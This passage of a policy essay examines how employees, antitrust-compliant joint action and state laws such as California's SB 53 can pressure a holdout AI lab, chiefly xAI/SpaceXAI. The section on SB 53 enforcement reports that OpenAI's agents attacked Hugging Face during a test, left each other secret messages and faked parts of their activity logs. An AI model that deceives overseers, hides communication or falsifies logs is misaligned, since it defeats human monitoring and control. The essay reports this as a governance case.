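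The signature list is much weaker evidence of pressure on a holdout. A copy in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatures on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The remaining 18 came from all other companies combined. At least ten of those 18 people worked somewhere other than xAI, so at most eight could have worked there.

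Employees at a holdout lab would do better to demand something specific that their own managers can grant, such as publishing xAI's risk tiers. Even ten signatures might matter if they came from the people who train the next model.

### Reporting wrongdoing

A whistleblower can provide evidence that no outsider could get, such as a deleted test result. This evidence helps most when the company has broken a law or told the public something false, because an agency then has grounds to act. The whistleblower may lose their job and spend years in court, and other labs may be reluctant to hire them.

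Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a California lawsuit that he repeatedly told supervisors the company was neglecting safety in developing Grok. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give a planned presentation on safety to its leaders. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) appeared the following June, a day before SpaceX's shares began trading. The court has not yet ruled on his claims.

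Existing laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but skipping a voluntary test may be legal. Confidentiality agreements can also keep people quiet. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that such agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies themselves, according to The Hill.

California's SB 53, signed the same month Kim says xAI fired him, partly addresses this. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains that frontier developers may not retaliate against "covered employees" who report a substantial danger to public safety or a violation of the law. These employees can report to managers, the state attorney general or federal regulators. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also provide an anonymous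 internal channel. Employees who face retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees.

The biggest weakness is that SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to see a falsified test may not qualify. The law also protects fewer people at a lab with fewer safety staff. If the Washington Post's count was right, it may have covered very few of xAI's employees.

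A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious AI dangers or violations of federal law, whether or not safety is part of their job, and companies could not make them sign those rights away. They would first complain to the Labor Department, but could go to court if it had not decided within 180 days. The option to go to court would help someone like the OceanGate employee whose complaint the department's safety agency never investigated. But Congress is at an impasse over AI legislation, so employees cannot count on having this protection soon.

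SpaceX's employees have one federal protection that they lacked before the merger and share sale. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act prohibits public companies from retaliating against staff who report securities fraud. It could protect an engineer who reported that SpaceX had lied to investors about Grok's safety tests, but probably not one who reported that the tests were too easy, unless the company had misled investors about them.

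### As AI does more of the research

According to Nolan, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing the large majority of the code merged into its codebase. Axios reports that some researchers expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI takes over more of the work of building new models. A lab that loses researchers can increasingly replace their work with computing power. In the test for whether a lever binds, this increases *S*, the amount a company can recover through substitutes.

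Suppose 10% of a lab's researchers resign. If people do half of the research and AI does the rest, the lab loses about 5% of its output. If people do only a tenth, it loses about 1%. This assumes the researchers do interchangeable work. If a few of them still choose the experiments and check the results, their departure could do much more damage, so a small group might keep a lot of influence after most of their colleagues have lost it.

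Automation also makes whistleblowing harder, because fewer people see what the lab is doing. AI agents usually leave detailed logs, which could be better evidence than an employee's memory, but someone still has to read them and be willing to report what they show.

Employees who want lasting safety commitments have a reason to press for them while labs still need their skills. The Maven protest suggests that they should seek terms in contracts or legislation, because a company can abandon its own policy once its staff have less power to object.

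## Acting jointly within antitrust law

Employees of rival labs signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 without committing their employers to anything. Two months later, four customers cited it in an antitrust lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Companies that jointly pressure a holdout would have much more to fear from this kind of lawsuit.

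Joint action is tempting because a holdout can usually replace a supplier or customer that acts alone. The small lab in the earlier examples would lose $20 million if its provider suspended it, but $60 million if every provider did.

An agreement among firms not to deal with another firm is a group boycott. If the boycott is illegal, the target can recover three times its losses, plus legal fees. If an illegal boycott by four providers cost the small lab $60 million, they would owe it $180 million in damages. The lab could collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that provider could not make the other three contribute.

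### Condemned outright or weighed for its effects

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that decides by itself whom to do business with has not made an agreement, so Section 1 does not apply to that decision.

Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, "per se", which means that once the plaintiff proves the agreement, the court will not consider reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", where defendants usually win. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market. The defendants can then point to benefits for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved them.

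Safety is hard to use as a defense under either approach. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Defendants therefore need to show that their agreement helps competition, for example by giving buyers reliable information about safety.

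Three Supreme Court decisions show how this applies to boycotts and standards.

In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), 176 dressmakers tried to stop other firms from copying their designs by refusing to sell to shops that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers joined the scheme. The Court held that the boycott was illegal and would have been even if copying had been against the law. AI labs therefore cannot defend a boycott by proving that the holdout did something wrong, because punishing wrongdoing is the government's job.

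*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) was more lenient. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing or an explanation. The Court refused to condemn this automatically, because the cooperative might not have had market power or control over anything the expelled shop needed to compete. A safety club could probably expel a lab that broke its rules if the lab lost only the right to use the club's logo, but expulsion would be much riskier legally if the lab also lost access to chips.

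*Allied Tube* (1988) concerned the National Fire Protection Association, the code-writing body that insurers founded. A manufacturer wanted the association's electrical code to approve plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Antitrust law normally lets companies lobby together for legislation, but the Supreme Court held that this protection did not cover packing a private association's vote, even though governments routinely adopted the code into law.

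The steel makers had followed the association's rules, and the safety question was real, since burning plastic pipe gives off toxic fumes. But the people who decided it had a financial interest in the answer. An AI standard is much easier to defend if independent experts write it and the labs cannot outvote them.

### The advertisers' boycott of X

The most relevant recent case involves X, which now belongs to SpaceX. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to keep ads away from harmful online content. GARM wrote common definitions of such content. Engadget's *Judge tosses out X's advertiser boycott lawsuit* describes the alliance as a way for advertisers to bargain with platforms over safety.

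Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022. X alleges that at least 18 companies linked to GARM stopped advertising there by the end of that year and that dozens more cut their spending. In July 2023, Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half.

It is hard to know how much of this GARM caused. Consumer brands have their own reasons to keep their ads away from hate speech, and some large advertisers left only in November 2023, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post.

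X sued the federation and several advertisers in August 2024, accusing them of illegally withholding billions of dollars. The federation closed GARM within days, saying the allegations had drained its resources. X added more advertisers to the lawsuit in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk’s advertising boycott lawsuit against X’s former sponsors*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also intervened in June 2025, when it let Omnicom, which buys advertising space for other companies, take over its rival Interpublic on condition that Omnicom not steer ads away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. The order stops Omnicom from making a political choice for all its clients, but each client can still tell Omnicom where not to place its own ads.

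Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's lawsuit on March 26, 2026. According to the American Antitrust Institute, she found that X had alleged neither harm to competition nor "antitrust injury", a loss that results from reduced competition. X had not claimed that the boycott would let a rival social network corner the market, according to LegalReader's *Federal Court Dismisses Twitter Lawsuit Against Jaded Advertisers* (2026). JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit* reports that Boyle also dismissed a similar lawsuit by the video site Rumble, but only because it had little to do with Texas.

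The federation settled with X anyway that July and promised never to revive GARM or create a similar program, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026).

X is still pursuing ten advertisers in the Fifth Circuit appeals court, and the Justice Department has taken X's side (MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026)). In November the advertisers argued that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk's takeover (Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*). The court had not yet ruled.

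The appeal could affect AI companies too. In *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (Yun, 2026), an antitrust scholar argues that buyers who bargain together can directly injure a seller even if none of its competitors takes part. If the court agrees, a lab could more easily sue customers that jointly refused to buy its model. The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, also thinks X adequately alleged an antitrust injury, but takes no position on whether the boycott harmed competition.

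Even Boyle's reasoning would protect cloud providers less than it protected the advertisers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build AI models, whereas Mars does not run a social network. If the three jointly cut off a lab, it could plausibly claim that its rivals were trying to corner the market.

The advertisers kept their brands away from content they disliked, and X lost a lot of money. But the advertisers did not get the moderation they wanted. Musk publicly and crudely told those who had left to go away, so he apparently valued refusing more than the lost revenue. Despite having a winning legal argument, the advertisers also lost GARM, and some of them were still in court more than two years after X first sued.

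### Four ways to work together

| Design | Example | Antitrust risk | Pressure on a holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm decides alone | A bank buys only models that have a system card | Low | Weak, unless many buyers choose the same rule |
| An independent body certifies and buyers choose | Hospitals look for a model that has passed an outside test | Fairly low if rivals do not control the body | Moderate |
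| Rivals share safety information | Labs warn each other about a new jailbreak | Moderate, depending on what they share | Mostly indirect |
| Rivals agree to cut off a holdout | Cloud providers all refuse to rent it chips | Very high | Strong |

Companies can each decide alone to follow the same public standard, without agreeing to do so. A company should write its policy before discussing it with competitors, record its own business reasons, and avoid offering to adopt it on the condition that others do. It can still publish the policy for others to copy.

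Public statements carry some risk, however. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. The leaders of the other three biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The subscribers' lawsuit, filed six days later, alleges that this exchange was an illegal agreement that made their subscriptions less valuable. Praising an essay seems far from making a binding deal, but the companies still have to pay lawyers to defend the case.

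**Independent certification** gives buyers a simple way to set the same requirement, and a holdout lab that loses buyers can win them back by passing the test. The certifier should publish its criteria, let any lab apply, keep fees low for small labs and hear appeals against its decisions.

Buyers must still make their own decisions. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a heater company said a gas industry association had unfairly denied its product a seal of approval, and that gas utilities then refused to supply gas for use in it. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed. A seal for AI models could create the same problem if cloud providers agreed to serve only the labs that had it.

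**Sharing information.** Labs can usually share testing methods or warnings about attacks with much less antitrust risk than release dates, prices or product plans. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect competitors copying their models' abilities, but ICLE cites a Bloomberg report that they were unsure how much they could lawfully share. In April 2026 the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, warned companies not to violate the law on "information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

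Sharing information puts little direct pressure on a holdout, though it makes careful testing cheaper for everyone else. The forum should be willing to admit the holdout on reasonable terms. If the shared information became essential for building a competitive model, excluding a rival could raise the problem the Court identified in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*.

**Cutting off a holdout** is closest to what the dressmakers did, and a court might rule it illegal without hearing any evidence about safety. Cloud companies that jointly refused to serve a rival lab would risk the kind of antitrust case that forced the film studios to give up their cinemas.

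An agreement among labs to pause their own work would also be risky, even though it excludes nobody. Felstead explains that courts may treat it as a limit on output, which they normally condemn outright. Separate contracts between each lab and a common auditor would be easier to defend, but one lab's failed test could still force its competitors to stop. The features that make a pause reliable, such as verification and penalties for breaking it, would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed.

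### What government approval could add

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the company's plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly cleared several plans for medical suppliers to work together, according to ProMarket. But the department can change its mind, and a letter does not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

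Encouragement from officials offers even less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-raising scheme by showing that federal employees knew of it and tacitly approved. So the labs' promise in the White House Accord to meet regularly and set standards does not protect whatever they agree to at those meetings from antitrust law.

Congress could give much stronger protection. Under existing law, a standards body that registers with the government can limit its liability to actual rather than triple damages, but the companies that take part don't get this protection. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements for national defense, and it gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defense against antitrust claims. Lawfare suggests modeling an AI exemption on the one for sharing information about cyberattacks.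 Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring labs to stop at defined danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

Anthropic has told the government that clearer antitrust rules "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards", according to ICLE. Amodei's September essay asked for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. OpenAI was less worried. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) had just promised that the company would work on shared standards "with or without government support", and Sam Altman said there was no need to wait for an exemption.

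By late 2026, there was no public sign that the labs had received a waiver or a favorable letter. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) notes that the Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the end of its term. The Justice Department and the FTC began asking for views on replacement guidance in February 2026. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

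Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. Those seem the right place to start. A letter approving a specific plan to share tests for bioweapons risk would settle more than a general statement that safety is important, and it would not let the labs coordinate their release dates.

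### Public protection or a shield for incumbents?

The argument for joint pressure is that competition does little to protect people who are not a lab's customers. Each lab may also believe it is more careful than its rivals and should therefore keep going. Felstead points out that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no lab paused.

Critics warn against letting large companies decide together what is safe. One of the Chamber's experts described a "long history" of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the big labs' request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable because the cost of testing falls hardest on newcomers.

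The content of an agreement matters more than the companies' motives. A standard that requires testing and publication leaves labs free to compete on price, quality and speed, while an agreement on when to release models or whom to supply restricts that competition. Regulators should also be wary of a standard that every founding member could pass without changing anything and that would shut out only small newcomers.

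Joint agreements can also be too easy on the holdout. The September lawsuit names SpaceXAI alongside its rivals because Musk endorsed the slowdown too. A plan that all four labs could endorse in a day probably did not require much of the least careful one. The chemical industry's program showed that membership can mean little when no one is expelled.

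## Falling back on laws already in force

The other levers work only if a customer, supplier, investor or rival is willing to give something up. A law applies to a holdout even if none of them is, though somebody still has to enforce it.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so most of the rules come from the states. California has turned some voluntary norms into legal duties, but it lets each lab write the safety rules the lab must follow. Older laws on deception and sexual images have probably put more of SpaceX's money at risk than these duties have.

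### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used for later modifications. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. xAI easily exceeds that threshold because its affiliates' revenue counts too.

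| Subject | What a large developer must do | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Where to set the danger thresholds |
| New models | Publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day of release | Which tests to run |
| Internal use | Send the state summaries of catastrophic risks, normally every three months | How to assess those risks |
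| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours when someone could soon be killed or badly hurt | Whether to report anything the law does not define as an incident |
| Public statements | Say nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework | What to promise |

The law is quite good at preventing unannounced lapses, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company can still weaken its rules openly, so xAI could replace its numerical limits with unpublished risk tiers in June 2026 as long as it gave its reasons.

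The timing rule is easier to enforce. Grok 4.5's model card is dated five days after the release, and Forkast reported that SpaceXAI had published no safety benchmarks with the model. If Grok 4.5 passed the computing threshold and xAI had not published the required summary elsewhere, the release looks like a violation.

It would be harder to prove that xAI had broken its own framework. Soon after California's governor signed SB 53, Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, warned that the law would make companies abide by policies like the one xAI had broken with Grok Code Fast 1. But the framework that xAI (2025) wrote to comply with SB 53 allowed for releases whose benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". xAI could have cited that exception to defend releasing a model that failed its honesty limit, and it has since dropped the limit. Under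 SB 53, a vague framework is therefore safer for a company than a precise one.

### Half an hour of revenue

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. SpaceX had revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025:

$18.67 billion ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $2.13 million an hour

The maximum penalty of $1 million is therefore about 28 minutes of SpaceX's revenue. If refusing a norm is worth $200 million a year to SpaceX, as in the earlier examples, California would have to win 200 maximum penalties a year to cancel out the gain. But one penalty might be enough to deter SpaceX from publishing a model card late, because publishing on time costs very little.

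New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It also requires safety frameworks, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Even the maximum penalty is less than SpaceX's revenue for an hour and a half. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favors light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

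### Has California enforced SB 53?

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that California had penalized anyone under SB 53. The first known accusation came in February, when the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

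The law mostly failed a harder test, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

California, New York and Illinois set a very high threshold for mandatory incident reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that these states define a reportable incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

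When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, outside investigators reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the case for deception much stronger than it was at the hearing. The state could still argue that the attack did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but a reporting rule is of limited use if officials need a full investigation to know whether it applies.

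Even when a lab must report an incident, it has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. From January 2027 the state will publish annual summaries, but the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes that these will be anonymized. Customers will not be able to learn from them which lab had the incident.

The law's supporters call its approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence, and the government checks their claims (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). The government's checking is the weaker part. ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy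 committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI may still face consequences under other laws.

### When a broken promise is illegal

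A lab can also face legal action for making false statements to the public. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that a lab's published framework may also fall under California's False Advertising Law.

Deception law can be harder on a company that tries to follow a safety norm and falls short than on one that openly refuses. If a lab tells hospitals that it tests whether each of its models can help someone make biological weapons, then skips the test, a regulator could argue that the lab deceived its customers. If the lab had never mentioned testing, the regulator would have no false promise to punish.

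SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but they can still write commitments that are almost impossible to break. In its December 2025 framework, for example, xAI said only that it "may" shut down a system whose continued operation would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe.

### The Grok images as a test

The sexualized images that Grok produced in the winter of 2025–26 are the best available test of how xAI responds to different kinds of pressure. There had been plenty of warning. Branch notes that Grok's new image tools had already produced explicit images of people without their consent in August 2024.

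- **Late December 2025 to early January 2026:** Users asked Grok to undress people in ordinary photographs. O'Shei (2026), in *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok*, cites an estimate of three million sexualized images in ten days, including roughly 23,000 depicting children. Public criticism grew quickly.
- **January 9:** xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Three senators asked Apple and Google to remove the apps.
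- **January 10–12:** Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation.
- **January 14:** Bonta announced an investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Later that day, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing.
- **January 16:** Bonta ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing the images and gave it five days to confirm what it was doing, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) sets out.
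- **February:** French authorities searched X's Paris offices. Bonta was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, and said xAI still allowed subscribers to make some sexualized content, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).
- **April:** NBC News found Grok still publicly generating sexualized images, including of actors and pop stars, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).
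- **May:** SpaceX's public filing disclosed a reserve of about $530 million for possible litigation losses, only partly because of Grok.
- **November and December:** Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, as Barmann (2026) reports in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*. New Mexico then sued Musk himself along with his companies, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

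xAI announced its main restrictions within a few weeks of the surge, so it can act quickly when it wants to. California's letter cannot have caused the January 14 restriction, because it came two days later. The announcement of the investigation might have contributed, but so might the foreign bans, Apple's private threat to remove Grok, or the public criticism. They came too close together for the timing to show which mattered most.

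The timing is also poor evidence that the problem was solved, since reporters were still finding new images months later.

The $530 million reserve equals about ten days of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, or 530 maximum penalties under SB 53. SpaceX has not said how much of it relates to Grok, but lawsuits could cost the company far more than a few SB 53 violations. The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits also allege a kind of deception because, according to O'Shei, they accuse the company of promoting strong protections while knowingly failing to block the images.

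SB 53 was in force when Bonta sent his letter, but he relied on older laws about child sexual abuse material, intimate images and unfair business practices. Those laws fit well because there were identifiable victims and the images themselves could be illegal. A lab that skips a bioweapons test may have harmed nobody yet, so a state would have a much weaker case against it.

### How xAI fights back

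A holdout can also try to get the law struck down. On December 29, 2025, xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta over AB 2013, a state law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) describes xAI's argument that the law takes its property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and compels it to speak, in violation of the First. Companies have a real interest in keeping valuable datasets secret, but AB 2013 requires only high-level summaries. xAI's own disclosure suggests how little a company might try to reveal. It names no dataset and states that Grok was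 trained on public internet data, data from third parties, users and contractors, and data xAI generated itself.

xAI has lost the first round. A federal court refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*. The appeal is not hopeless. In 2024 the same appeals court sided with X against parts of another California law, which required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content.

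A victory for xAI could help it challenge SB 53, which also requires companies to publish information. SB 53 would be easier to defend against the trade-secrets argument because it lets companies redact secrets if they explain why.

In April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado over a law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating. The law firm Baker Botts reports that xAI objects to having to alter Grok's training and answers, and that violations could cost up to $20,000 each. xAI argues that developing a model is a form of expression, according to PPC Land. If the courts accepted that argument broadly, states would find it much harder to require safer training than to require disclosure.

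### Could Washington override the states?

Federal law can override state law, a power called preemption. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on most state AI laws but did not pass it. Trump's December 2025 order against those laws could only call for new legislation, because a president cannot repeal a state law by order.

The administration has looked for other ways to override state AI laws, and the Federal Communications Commission asked whether it could use its own powers to do so. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposing state regulation of frontier AI, even as states increasingly agree on requiring published safety frameworks.

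California's SB 53 was still in force in late 2026. A single federal standard could be stronger than SB 53 and save companies from following several sets of rules. But a federal law that blocked state rules without replacing them would mostly return labs to voluntary promises.

### Proposals to make the norms binding

Some labs now want stricter rules. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor for serious incidents while they train and test models, and to strengthen security throughout development. It had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Monitoring during development would address the Hugging Face problem, because the attack happened during a test.

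In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI itself warned in 2025 that small companies would struggle with compliance costs.

In December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Supporters of the bill call the proposed restrictions "speed limits".

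Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require frontier labs to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. It would let the government block dangerous training, and it might also make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

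David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping rules for their own benefit, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since Anthropic already does much of what the plan would require. But the waiting period would affect the leading labs first, including Anthropic, because they are the most likely to have a much stronger model. Congress could also exempt small companies, as SB 53 does from most of its duties, and SpaceX can't plausibly claim to be too small to afford testing.

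Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine argued in November that the ban would criminalize AI that already exists. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

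Under Amodei's plan, a holdout could keep building if it met the same safety requirements as its rivals. The Sanders and Casar bill would stop careful labs too, so it makes sense mainly for people who think that even careful companies cannot build superintelligence safely. Neither federal plan had become law by early December, and because Trump opposes federal legislation, state rules are more realistic for now.
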